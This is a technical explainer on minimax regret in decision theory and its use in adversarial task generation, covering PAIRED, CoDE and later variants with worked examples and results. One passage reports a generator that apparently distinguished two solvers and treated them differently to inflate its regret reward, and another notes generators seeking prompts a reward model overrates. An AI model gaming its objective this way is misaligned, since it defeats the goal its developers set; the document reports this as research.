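# Minimax regret in adversarial training and prompt generation for AI systems

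## Regret, worst cases and the game between generator and solver

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options whose results depend on circumstances of unknown probability. An option's regret in a given circumstance is the difference between the best result attainable there and the option's own result. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 in reaction to a more pessimistic rule that compares options only by their worst results. Economists have applied it to medical treatment and climate policy, and since 2020 machine-learning researchers have used it to decide what an AI system should train on.

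In machine learning, the minimax regret rule takes the form of a game between a generator and a solver. The generator chooses or writes tasks, such as text prompts, maze levels or whole simulated environments. The solver is the model in training, and it learns by attempting those tasks. The generator's reward is the solver's regret, which is the gap between the best attainable score on a task and the solver's own score. The generator therefore gains when the solver does badly on a task that can be done well. It gains nothing from an impossible task, because the best attainable score is as low as the solver's.

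### Training a language model by reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Developers first train it to predict text and then adjust it by reward. The model samples responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more probable. For a mathematics problem or a computer program the score can come from a mechanical check. Advice, summaries and most other requests allow no such check, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a score r(x, y) so that the probability of a person preferring y to y′ is

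1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any of the predictions for that prompt, so comparisons of this kind cannot determine how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's.

A reward model is reliable mainly for responses that resemble the ones people compared. A solver that pursues the score without restraint tends to drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the solver for moving away from the starting model. If π is the solver and π₀ the starting model, the score on prompt x becomes

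V(π, x) = average of r(x, y) over the solver's responses − β × KL(π, π₀ on x).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the solver's own responses. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and the constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. On a single prompt, the response probabilities that maximise V are proportional to π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the starting model tilted towards high reward. Any other solver falls short of this maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted model. Regret on a prompt is therefore well defined, as long as the same penalty applies to both terms of the subtraction. Computing the maximum exactly requires a sum over every possible response, so practical methods estimate regret instead.

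Ordinary training maximises the average of V over a fixed collection of prompts. A kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the collection carries 1% of the weight, so the solver loses little on average by neglecting it, and a kind that is missing carries no weight. The target distribution, meaning the prompts that users will bring, may have a quite different mix and is usually unknown at training time. The problem is harder for a general assistant, because people have preferences about responses to prompts that nobody could list in advance. Eva, a method in which a language model rewrites its own training prompts, aims to satisfy these open-ended preferences and uses a minimax-regret game as a substitute for that objective.

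### Three rules for an unknown mix of tasks

In their textbook *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) set out the decision-theory problem of choosing without probabilities as a table with one row for each option and one column for each "state of nature". Here the rows are the solvers that training could produce and the columns are tasks. The regret of solver π on task x is R(π, x) = M(x) − V(π, x), where M(x) is the best attainable score on that task. The policy or score that supplies M(x) is called the comparator.

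The oldest rule, usually credited to Laplace, treats every state as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average payoff. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the states are divided. If each prompt counts as a state, a request listed in ten paraphrases gets ten times the weight of a request listed once.

Abraham Wald's rule, maximin reward, picks the option whose lowest reward is highest. Luce and Raiffa illustrate a standard complaint with two options, one with a reward of 0 in the first state and 100 in the second, and the other with a reward of 1 in both. Maximin picks the second option, and would still pick it if its reward shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, recounts Savage's further objection that it can lead people to disregard evidence. A planner who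 uses maximin to choose between two treatments after a randomised trial makes the same choice whatever the trial found.

Savage's own rule, minimax regret, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a result and the best result possible in the same state. In the example above, the largest regret is 1 for the risky option (in the first state) and 99 for the sure payment (in the second), so the rule selects the risky option.

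A hypothetical example with three prompts shows how all three rules apply to solvers. One prompt is easy, one is hard, and one is impossible, meaning that no response to it scores above zero.

| Prompt | Best attainable | Solver A | Solver B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

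Solver A ranks first by average score, with 0.433 to solver B's 0.417. Both have a lowest score of 0, on the impossible prompt, so they tie under maximin reward. Solver B ranks first under minimax regret because its largest regret is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for A. Ties under maximin are typical because a single impossible task gives every solver the same lowest score. A generator rewarded when solvers score low will keep presenting that task indefinitely, even though solvers can learn nothing from it.

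Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, matched these three rules to three ways of producing training levels for a maze-solving agent. Random levels correspond to Laplace's rule, levels from a generator that minimizes the agent's reward to Wald's, and levels from a generator that maximizes the agent's regret to Savage's. Their method, PAIRED, uses the third approach and estimates regret with a second solver.

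Maximin reward and minimax regret agree when the best attainable score is the same on every task. Regret is then a constant minus the solver's score, so the solver with the highest minimum score also has the smallest maximum regret. This is true, for example, of pass/fail tasks that can all be solved with certainty. The more the best attainable score varies between tasks, the further the two rules can diverge.

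Noise has the same effect as impossibility. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example from supervised learning. A model must estimate a mean, and its loss is the average squared distance between its estimate and the data. In one distribution the data always equal 0.1; in the other they are a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The available estimates are 0.3, with losses of 0.04 and 0.29, and 0.6, with losses of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, although 0.3 is nearer the true means overall. This happens because every estimate has a loss of at least 0.25 on the coin toss, and that unavoidable loss dominates the comparison. Regret removes it by subtracting the loss of the best available estimate for each distribution. The largest regret is then 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21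 for 0.6, so minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

The same paper also gives an example that counts against minimax regret. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on one distribution, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Minimax regret picks the second model, and minimising the worst loss picks the third. The third is arguably the better choice, since its loss is barely higher than the second's on the first distribution and 0.5 lower on the other. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, an arbitrarily small advantage in one state can outweigh a considerable advantage in another. Every rule that depends on a single extreme value has this defect, including maximin.

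Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares such rules by the axioms they satisfy, which are conditions one might want any reasonable rule to meet. Luce and Raiffa report the later version of his results, which covers ten conditions and four rules: the three discussed here and Leonid Hurwicz's weighted mixture of an option's best and worst outcomes. Three of the conditions distinguish the three rules discussed here from one another.

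| Condition | Average | Maximin reward | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to every option's score in one state leaves the ranking unchanged | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Listing the same state twice leaves the ranking unchanged | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Adding a new option leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged | Meets | Meets | Fails |

No rule can satisfy every desirable condition. Milnor showed that the first and last of these conditions, together with a complete ranking, indifference to labels and respect for strict dominance, force averaging, which fails the condition about duplicate states.

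To motivate the condition about constants, Luce and Raiffa imagine a decision-maker who receives a $10 bonus in one state whatever they choose. The bonus should not affect the choice. The condition matters for language models because a reward model fitted to comparisons within a prompt leaves each prompt's level undetermined, as shown above. Under maximin reward, that arbitrary level could determine which prompt counts as the worst. Regret subtracts two scores on the same prompt, so the level cancels. The comparison formula also partly answers another of Chernoff's objections, that nobody had shown a drop in utility from 5 to 3 to be equivalent to a drop from 11 to 9. Under the formula, equal drops correspond to equal odds that a person prefers the better response, but the formula does not establish that equal odds mean equal harm.

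### The game and its equilibrium

So far each rule has picked one solver, but in the game both players may randomise. The solver's side may play A on some occasions and B on others, and the generator may draw its prompts from any distribution. The game is zero-sum, so the solver loses whatever regret the generator gains.

If the solver plays A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected regret is 0.3(1 − q) on the easy prompt and 0.5q + 0.25(1 − q) on the hard one. The two are equal at q = 1/11, where both are 3/11, or about 0.273, slightly better than B's worst-case regret of 0.3 when played alone. If the generator plays the easy prompt with probability p and the hard one otherwise, its expected return is 0.5(1 − p) against A and 0.3p + 0.25(1 − p) against B. These are equal at p = 5/11, where both are again 3/11, so the generator plays the easy prompt 5/11 of the time and the hard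 one 6/11. It never plays the impossible prompt, because that prompt returns zero and any probability placed on it would lower the generator's return.

At this point neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The common number, 3/11, is the value of the game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies on each side has such a value. In the present notation, with σ for a randomised choice of solver and λ for a distribution over tasks,

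min over σ of max over λ of R(σ, λ) = max over λ of min over σ of R(σ, λ).

The left side lets the generator respond to the solver, and the right side lets the solver respond to the generator. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference if both players can randomise. If each player in the example must instead commit to a single choice, the value is 0.3 when the generator moves second and 0.25 when it moves first. The theorem extends to infinitely many strategies when both strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, in the case of network weights) and the payoff is continuous. Some such condition is necessary, because some games with discontinuous payoffs have no value.

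A language model fits these conditions fairly well. Its vocabulary is finite, so capping prompt length makes the set of prompts finite too, though very large, and the expected score varies continuously with the weights. But the theorem provides a randomised choice among networks, whereas training usually produces one network. A single network with enough capacity can imitate the mixture by randomising its responses. A smaller one may be unable to, and then a gap like the one between 0.25 and 0.3 in the example appears in practice.

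In medicine, randomising can mean dividing patients between treatments. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a planner who can do this but knows only bounds on how well two treatments work. If neither treatment is certain to be better, a planner using minimax regret assigns some patients to each, in proportions that balance the two possible errors. A planner using maximin gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound.

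The solver's strategy in any equilibrium is a minimax-regret strategy. Let σ be the solver's equilibrium strategy, λ the generator's, and v the value of the game. The generator cannot gain by switching, so σ has regret of at most v on every task. The solver cannot gain either, so every alternative to σ has expected regret of at least v against λ, and therefore regret of at least v on some task. Hence no alternative has a maximum regret below v, and σ attains the minimum.

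Luce and Raiffa warn against taking such games too literally, since nature does not act to increase anyone's losses. The objection has little force in training, where the generator is an optimiser working against the solver. It applies at deployment, however, because most users do not pick their prompts to expose the model's largest regret. A solver that prepares for the worst case gives up some performance on their prompts.

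### A bound for any target distribution

What the solver gets in exchange is a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the target distribution. Suppose that its largest regret over a set of tasks is v. Then for any distribution D over the same tasks,

average of M(x) over D − average of V(π, x) over D ≤ v.

The left side is the average of R(π, x) over D. Each term is at most v, so the average is too. This holds regardless of how the solver's regrets arose. For an equilibrium mixture, V is the expected score over the random choice of solver.

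No bound smaller than v holds for every D, since a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst task produces a shortfall of exactly v. The minimax-regret solver therefore has the best guarantee of this type. The comparator is also demanding, because M(x) may come from a different policy on each task. Agarwal and Zhang compare the model with the best single model for each distribution. The shortfall against that comparator is never larger, since no single model's average score can exceed the average of M(x).

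Suppose the target distribution for the invented prompts is 90% easy and 10% hard. Solver B then falls short by an average of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.295, which is within its guaranteed bound of 0.3. Solver A falls short by only 0.05, so A would be a much better choice for someone who knew in advance that users' prompts would follow this distribution.

Dennis and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose that all successes score between S₁ and S₂, all failures score between F₁ and F₂, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure, S₁ − F₂, exceeds the spread within either class. If some policy succeeds on every solvable task, minimax regret selects such a policy. A policy that fails on a solvable task has regret of at least S₁ − F₂ on that task. A policy that succeeds on every solvable task has smaller regret, at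 most S₂ − S₁ on solvable tasks and F₂ − F₁ on the others. Maximin reward gives no such guarantee if even one task is unsolvable. The result depends most on the assumption that the available policies include one that succeeds on every solvable task.

The bound holds only over the same set of tasks, which is a severe restriction for open-ended preferences. Manski (2026) states that decision theory starts from a list of known unknowns and does not address possibilities missing from it. A generator that writes its own prompts can enlarge the list, but the guarantee does not cover prompts it could not or would not produce. Agarwal and Zhang quantify this restriction for learning from n examples. Their fitted model's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable one by a term of order B/√n, where B caps how many times more probable any example can be under a target distribution than under the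 training distribution. If users bring prompts that had zero probability in training, no finite B exists.

Errors in the reward model carry over into measured regret. If the model misjudges every response by at most ε, the true regret can exceed the measured regret by up to 2ε, ε each from the comparator's and the solver's scores. The bigger problem is that errors are uneven. A generator searching for high regret will tend to produce prompts where the reward model badly overrates some attainable response, because measured regret is largest there.

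Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. In the example, a generator facing A does best with the hard prompt. If the solver responds by switching to B, the generator does best with the easy prompt, and the solver's best reply to that is A again. If each player keeps responding to the other's latest move, this cycle repeats indefinitely. The relevant value of v is the trained solver's largest regret over all tasks. Developers observe only the largest regret the generator has found, which may be lower.

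All of this assumes that v is above zero. A solver that can choose its response to each prompt independently can give the best response to every one. Its regret is then zero everywhere, and its average and lowest scores are both the highest possible, so all three rules accept it. The rules can favour different solvers when something prevents this. The network may have too little capacity, so that improving on hard prompts worsens performance on easy ones, as with solvers A and B. Information may be hidden from the solver, as when two users type the same request to summarise a contract, but one wants the legal risks and the other a plain account, so no single response suits both. Or training may stop before the solver has learned everything it could, in which case the rule determines which prompts it practised on most. Large language models have a lot of capacity, so unfinished training is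 the most likely reason for the choice of rule to matter for them, although hidden information remains however long training lasts.

### When a new option reverses the ranking

Chernoff thought the most serious objection to minimax regret was that removing an option the rule rejects can change which of the others it picks. He thought an undesirable strategy should not affect the choice among the rest, a principle known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is the condition that minimax regret fails in Milnor's comparison.

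The example with three prompts contains such a reversal. If the comparator is the better of A and B on each prompt, the best attainable score on the hard prompt is 0.55, from B. Solver A's largest regret is then 0.25 and solver B's is still 0.3, so the rule picks A. Adding a specialist, solver C, which scores 0.8 on the hard prompt and 0 on the other two, raises the comparator on the hard prompt to 0.8. A's largest regret becomes 0.5, and the rule picks B. Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B even though C's own regret of 1.0 on the easy prompt is too high for the rule to pick it. Randomising does not prevent this effect, because the optimal mixture goes from using A 6/11 of the time to using A 1/11 of the time, and it never uses C.

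Luce and Raiffa show that comparing options only two at a time, to keep third options from interfering, can produce circular preferences with no best option. Suppose options A, B and C score (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) in three states. When each pair is compared by largest regret, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Defenders of the rule dispute that the principle deserves such authority. Manski (2019) points out that Chernoff gave no argument for it beyond his own conviction, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's view that consistency axioms cannot by themselves settle whether a way of choosing is sound. Manski's own reply is that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option gives at least as much welfare in every state and more in some. In that case, violating the principle never leads the rule to a plainly inferior choice. This is a good defence of the rule's choice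 from a given set, but it is less useful to someone who does not know which set to use.

Holding the comparator fixed removes the reversal. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) works with sets of options in which certain members fix the best result in every state at zero. Adding another option that never exceeds zero then leaves the regrets of the earlier ones unchanged. A trainer could similarly declare 1.0 to be the best attainable score on every prompt, and discovering a new solver would not change the ranking of the existing ones. But every solver would then have a regret of 1.0 on the impossible prompt, so the generator would select it and the rule would revert to maximin reward. For the rule to ignore impossible tasks, the comparator has to track what is attainable, which means it changes whenever someone finds a better policy. The comparator is therefore part of the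 training objective. Two methods that minimise the largest regret over the same prompts, with the same reward, can still prefer different solvers if they measure the best attainable score differently.

### Regret on a task and regret over time

Researchers in online learning define regret differently. A learner's cumulative regret over T rounds is the total reward that the best single action in hindsight would have earned, minus the total reward the learner collected. For someone who tries several slot machines over an evening, it is the difference between what the best machine would have paid if played all evening and what the player actually won. Dennis and colleagues trace both meanings to Savage's rule, which led to a theory of sequential decisions, which in turn led to the modern literature on bandits, the formal version of the slot-machine problem.

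A learner can have zero cumulative regret and still have high task regret. Suppose easy and hard prompts alternate, and a learner chooses between A and B each time without knowing which prompt is coming. The best fixed choice is A, which averages 0.65 against 0.625 for B. A learner that always plays A therefore has zero cumulative regret, but its task regret is 0.5 on every hard prompt. Cumulative regret measures a learning process against one fixed alternative over a whole sequence, whereas task regret measures a finished solver against the best result possible on each task.

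One method for solving the game uses both kinds of regret. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose cumulative regret, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks towards zero whatever its opponent does. Agarwal and Zhang, following a line of work begun by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in 1996, set such a learner against a player that gives its best response each round. Their method needs only a routine for fitting a model to reweighted data. Suppose the generator is the no-regret learner and the solver gives its best response to the generator's current distribution over tasks. The solver's expected regret in each round is then at most v, the value of the game, so the generator's average payoff over the rounds is also at most v. If the generator's average cumulative regret has fallen to ε, no single task, played in every round, would have given it an average payoff of more than v + ε. A solver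 drawn at random from all the rounds therefore has an expected regret of at most v + ε on every task.

The argument requires an exact best response in each round, which gradient training of a large network only approximates. The theorem also applies to the whole collection of solvers from all rounds, but developers normally release the final solver, and the theorem doesn't bound that solver's regret.

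## PAIRED: measuring regret with a second solver

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) brought regret-based task generation into machine learning. Dennis and colleagues published it in 2020 and tested it mainly on agents that search small mazes for a goal. It uses the score of a second solver, the antagonist, as the comparator. Researchers have since improved on PAIRED, some by keeping the antagonist and changing how the networks train, others by removing or replacing the antagonist. *SPADE* (2026), for instance, compares a language model with the same model given a hint. Many of these later designs respond to problems that arose with PAIRED between 2020 and 2023.

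### Environments with free parameters

An agent trained in a simulator tends to do badly on tasks that differ even slightly from its training tasks, as Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain in *PAIRED*, an introduction to the method. Varying the training tasks helps, but someone has to decide how to vary them. For example, the developer of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin can easily state that an object may lie anywhere in the bin, but may not know which arrangements are typical.

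Dennis and colleagues therefore ask the developer only for an underspecified environment, a simulator with some features left as free parameters. In the mazes, these are the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls. Each complete setting of the parameters is one task. Unsupervised environment design is their term for the problem of automatically choosing settings that suit the agent's current abilities.

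In a randomly generated maze, the walls rarely form corridors, so the agent can usually walk almost straight to the goal and learns little about navigation. A purely adversarial generator, which is rewarded when the agent scores low, is worse because it walls off the goal, so the agent can learn nothing.

### How the algorithm works

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once: the generator, the solver and the antagonist. The solver and antagonist have the same design but learn separately. Each round of training has four steps.

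1. The generator builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It places the agent, then the goal, and then has 50 turns to place walls. A wall on an occupied square has no effect, so the generator can also build emptier mazes.
2. The solver and the antagonist each attempt this maze several times. They see only a patch of 5 by 5 squares and the direction they face, and must rely on memory for the rest.
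3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the solver's average return, where a return is the total reward from one attempt.
4. A reinforcement-learning update adjusts each of the three networks to increase its own reward.

The generator and the antagonist both receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the solver receives its negative. Neither solver can affect the other's return on a given maze, so each maximizes its reward by finding the goal as quickly as possible. Dennis and colleagues also tried using regret only for the generator and giving the two solvers the ordinary maze reward. The solvers then learned to complete longer mazes, probably because the other solver's luck no longer added noise to their reward. But the version with regret for all three players did better on the mazes used for tuning, and the published test results come from it.

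An agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and one that fails earns 0. This time penalty makes the generator favour easy tasks. With 250 steps allowed, an antagonist that reaches a goal in 10 steps earns 0.964, and one that needs 80 steps earns 0.712. If the solver fails in both mazes, the generator gains more from the one with the shorter route. It therefore does best with the easiest maze that the solver cannot yet complete. As the solver improves, the generator has to build harder mazes, which produces a curriculum without anyone designing it.

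Because the regret estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt, the generator can gain from mazes that the solver completes unreliably, even when the antagonist is no better. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and both solvers succeed with probability p. Over n attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected estimate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p. With p = 0.5 and four attempts, this is about 0.44. With two attempts, it is p(1 − p), which is highest when the solvers succeed half the time.

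### What the theorems guarantee

The main theoretical argument for regret is the previous section's theorem. If the worst success outscores the best failure by more than scores vary among successes or among failures, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable task, provided such a policy exists.

Dennis and colleagues give an example in which averaging fails this test. Scores from 75 to 100 count as success and scores from −1 to 0 as failure. A reliable policy scores 75 on each of five tasks. Five other policies each score 100 on four of the tasks and 0 on the fifth, with a different failed task for each policy. With equal weights, the reliable policy averages 75 and the others 80, so averaging picks a policy that fails on one task. Changing the weights doesn't help, because at least one of the other five policies always averages 80 or more. Minimizing the largest regret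 picks the reliable policy, because its largest regret is 25 and each of the others has a largest regret of 100.

The maze reward does not meet the theorem's condition. A success earns between 0.1 and almost 1 and a failure earns 0, so the gap between a failure and the slowest success is only 0.1, while the rewards for success vary by about 0.9. For example, one solver might reach every reachable goal but sometimes take 240 steps where 10 would do, while another is quick everywhere except in one maze with an 80-step route, where it fails. Their largest regrets are about 0.83 and 0.71, so the solver that fails ranks better under minimax regret. Reducing the time penalty from 0.9 to 0.4 would restore the guarantee but weaken the preference for easy tasks.

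The equilibrium theorem for the three-player game assumes that the players are in a Nash equilibrium and that the generator and antagonist could not gain by changing their strategies together. Under these assumptions, the solver plays a minimax-regret strategy.

The proof merges the generator and antagonist into a single player that picks both a task and a rival policy. This player gains whatever the solver loses, so the game is a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax theorem applies. On any task, the merged player's best choice of rival is the best policy for that task, so the difference between the rival's return and the solver's is the solver's true regret.

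A hypothetical example shows why the assumption about joint changes is necessary. Suppose neither the solver nor the antagonist can use a key, and the generator builds only open mazes, which both complete perfectly. If only the antagonist changed, by learning to use keys, it would gain nothing, because no maze has a locked door. If only the generator changed, by adding locked doors, it would gain nothing either, because the antagonist would fail along with the solver. The starting situation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but the solver would fail in any maze with a locked door. The generator and antagonist would have to change together to expose this weakness.

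Dennis and colleagues prove only that, without coordination, the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every task. The solver could always copy the antagonist and bring the estimated regret to zero, so at equilibrium the estimate cannot be positive. The generator picks the task where the estimate is largest, so the estimate cannot be positive on any other task either.

In the coordinated equilibrium, the solver can still copy the antagonist, so the estimate is again at most zero. No pair of task and rival policy can beat the solver either, so its true regret is zero on every task. Three separately randomising players can therefore satisfy the theorem only where a single solver can be the best on every task.

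In the previous section's three-prompt example, the lowest regret any solver could achieve was 3/11. To keep the solver's regret at that value, the antagonist would have to play solver A whenever the generator picked the easy prompt and the specialist C whenever it picked the hard one. A merged player can coordinate its choices of prompt and solver this way. An antagonist trained as a separate network can do so only as far as it can recognise each task and has the capacity to handle it well.

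Both equilibrium results also assume that training reaches an equilibrium, which gradient training of several networks often fails to do. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proved convergence for a reformulated two-player game in which the generator and the solver learn at separate rates.

### Experiments with mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes, a hostile generator, and a version with several hostile generators and solvers. The last was a stand-in for POET, an earlier method that evolves terrain for a simulated walker. They measured what an agent had learned by the length of the shortest route through the mazes it completed. This length kept growing under PAIRED but stayed roughly level under the other methods. PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short routes and gradually became more complex.

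They then tested the agents on six kinds of maze that did not appear in training. All the methods did reasonably well on the simplest ones. The two hardest were hand-designed layouts named Labyrinth and Maze.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Hostile generator | 10% | 0% |
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

Each figure covers ten attempts by each of five separately trained agents, so 18% means nine successes in 50. Fifty attempts are enough to show that agents trained with PAIRED learned something the others did not, but too few to show how much. However, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that PAIRED performed only about as well as random mazes in a standard version of this environment.

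In a second experiment, the solver controlled a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward, and the generator applied extra twisting forces to its joints. Over the first 300 rounds, the researchers raised the generator's maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own. The hostile generator then drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED generator, whose reward depends on the antagonist succeeding, left the task feasible. Its solver also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction.

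*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a related trial that failed. Dennis and colleagues let the generator alter the resistance of a robot's joints during each attempt, and it appeared to tell the two solvers apart. It pushed noticeably harder against the solver and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between their scores without teaching the solver anything useful. The researchers never fully established how it did this, but the solvers' movements may have become different enough to identify them.

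Regret compares two scores on the same task, but here the solvers no longer had the same task. The published hopping experiment prevents this because its generator observes only the time step and applies the same forces to both solvers. The equilibrium theorem requires the generator and antagonist to cooperate, but that cooperation must be limited to choosing the task.

### When the antagonist is weak or stuck

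Leaving aside the effect of taking the best of several attempts, a short calculation shows what PAIRED's generator really maximises. If M is the best attainable score on a task, then

antagonist's score − solver's score = (M − solver's score) − (M − antagonist's score).

The estimate is the solver's regret minus the antagonist's regret. It is therefore accurate only when the antagonist performs close to the best possible. If both solvers fail, the estimate is zero, so PAIRED avoids impossible tasks but also excludes solvable tasks that neither solver has learned to do.

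The two solvers train on the same tasks, so they tend to lack the same skills. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* describes a real case of the hypothetical example with keys. In mazes with locked doors, the antagonist and the solver both did poorly because neither had met the obstacle before. The generator therefore got little reward for mazes that required a key and seldom built them, and the solver did extremely badly on test mazes that needed one.

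At the start of training the problem is worse, because neither solver can do anything. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that set the contents of the grid one square at a time. Its solvers completed mazes with an average route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the generator that places one object at a time. The researchers' explanation is that an untrained generator of the first kind mostly produces impossible mazes, so both solvers score zero and the generator gets no signal to improve.

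One remedy is to let whichever solver does better on a task act as the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tested this with two solvers and with larger populations. On the hard test mazes, both versions did better than training on random mazes or with a hostile generator, but worse than PAIRED with a fixed antagonist. Dennis and colleagues suggest this is because a changing antagonist cannot coordinate with the generator.

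### Learning to use websites

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in a harder environment. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, they trained agents to fill in forms on artificial websites. The generator assembled each site from 40 kinds of page element, such as text boxes, menus and "submit" buttons. The agent received instructions, for example a destination and a departure date, and had to enter each item in the right place.

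The original PAIRED failed to learn in this environment. Early in training, both solvers scored almost equally badly, so the estimated regret was tiny and gave the generator little signal. Gur and colleagues also point out that if the antagonist stops improving, the objective only pushes the solver to match the antagonist. They replaced the estimate with the better of the two scores minus their average, which equals half the absolute difference between them. This number is positive whenever the scores differ, whichever solver is ahead, and both solvers keep learning. But the change removes the fixed opposition between solver and antagonist that the equilibrium theorem relies on.

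They also added a "budget" for difficulty, which rewarded the generator for adding elements to the page when the better solver was doing well and for leaving them out when it was doing badly. With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of some tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on websites they had not seen in training.

A later version of the work, *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* by Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), names the revised method CoDE and compares it with PAIRED, which also uses two solvers.

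| Task on unseen websites | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 20% | 92% |
| Enter an address | 8% | 98% |
| Enter payment details | 16% | 93% |
| Book a flight | 20% | 95% |
| Shop | 6% | 95% |

CoDE solved 45% of mazes built from several subtasks, such as finding a key and opening a door, while PAIRED solved 16%. Success rates were lower on websites assembled from 3,500 elements of real pages, ranging from 63% on one level of the login task to 9% on the hardest payment forms.

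Only part of these large gains is evidence for using regret. The new regret estimate improved on PAIRED's even without the budget, but the budget alone was enough for easier tasks such as payment forms, and harder tasks needed both. The budget also uses the number of page elements to measure difficulty, and Gur and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure may not always be available. A prompt that asks for advice, for example, has no obvious equivalent to this count.

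Gur and colleagues also identify a setting where even a perfect comparator would not help. If every task is solvable and the reward depends only on success or failure, maximising regret is the same as minimising the solver's reward, as the previous section showed. If the task is a chain of N steps, and an untrained agent's probability of completing it shrinks exponentially in N, the generator makes the chain as long as it can. Regret produces a gradual curriculum only if the reward is also higher when success is quick or easy.

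### Stabilising the learned generator

By 2023 the leading methods for environment design drew levels at random and then selected or edited the useful ones, instead of training a generator. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* whether PAIRED could match these methods. PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it must make dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, and the two solvers that determine this reward keep changing.

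One fault they found was that the generator settled on a narrow range of designs, and its mazes became emptier as training went on. To fix this, they gave the generator and both solvers an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied. Earlier researchers had seen the same problem. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) found that a generator trained on regret alone proposed much less diverse goals than one with an entropy term and a memory of past experience. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) had kept PAIRED's generator but added a store of high-regret levels for the solvers to repeat.

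The other fault appeared in a car-racing game, where the generator draws a track by placing 12 points. The solver fell behind the antagonist early and never recovered. After about two million training steps the tracks became very simple, and after five million the solver still could not drive around plain loops that the antagonist handled easily. The generator was following the regret objective, since it had found easy tasks that the solver failed. But the solver's training was too weak for it to learn from these tasks, so the generator kept getting rewarded for the same tracks.

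Mediratta and colleagues therefore made the solver imitate the antagonist by penalising the KL divergence between their action distributions. In one version the antagonist also imitated the solver. The table compares the original method, the best combination of these changes, and a leading method without a learned generator. The racing figures are average scores on 20 test tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, and the maze figures are the average share of 12 test mazes solved.

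| Environment | PAIRED | Best modified PAIRED | Method without a learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | 26 | 641 | 531 (Robust PLR) |
| Mazes with up to 25 walls | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.64 (Robust PLR) |
| Mazes with up to 60 walls | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

The best combination differed between environments. Racing worked best with the entropy bonus and imitation in both directions, the sparser mazes with the bonus and imitation by the solver alone, and the denser mazes with only the bonus. Imitation without the bonus lowered the score in the sparser mazes from 0.24 to 0.18. A developer with a new environment would therefore have to search for the right combination using test levels that resemble the target distribution, even though the method is meant to prepare for tasks that nobody can specify.

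In their reruns of the original PAIRED, agents solved the Labyrinth test 27% of the time after training in the sparser mazes and 46% after training in the denser ones, in line with the 40% reported in 2020. On Maze they succeeded 0% and 1% of the time, compared with 18% in 2020. The training conditions were not identical, but the 2020 success on Maze looks fragile.
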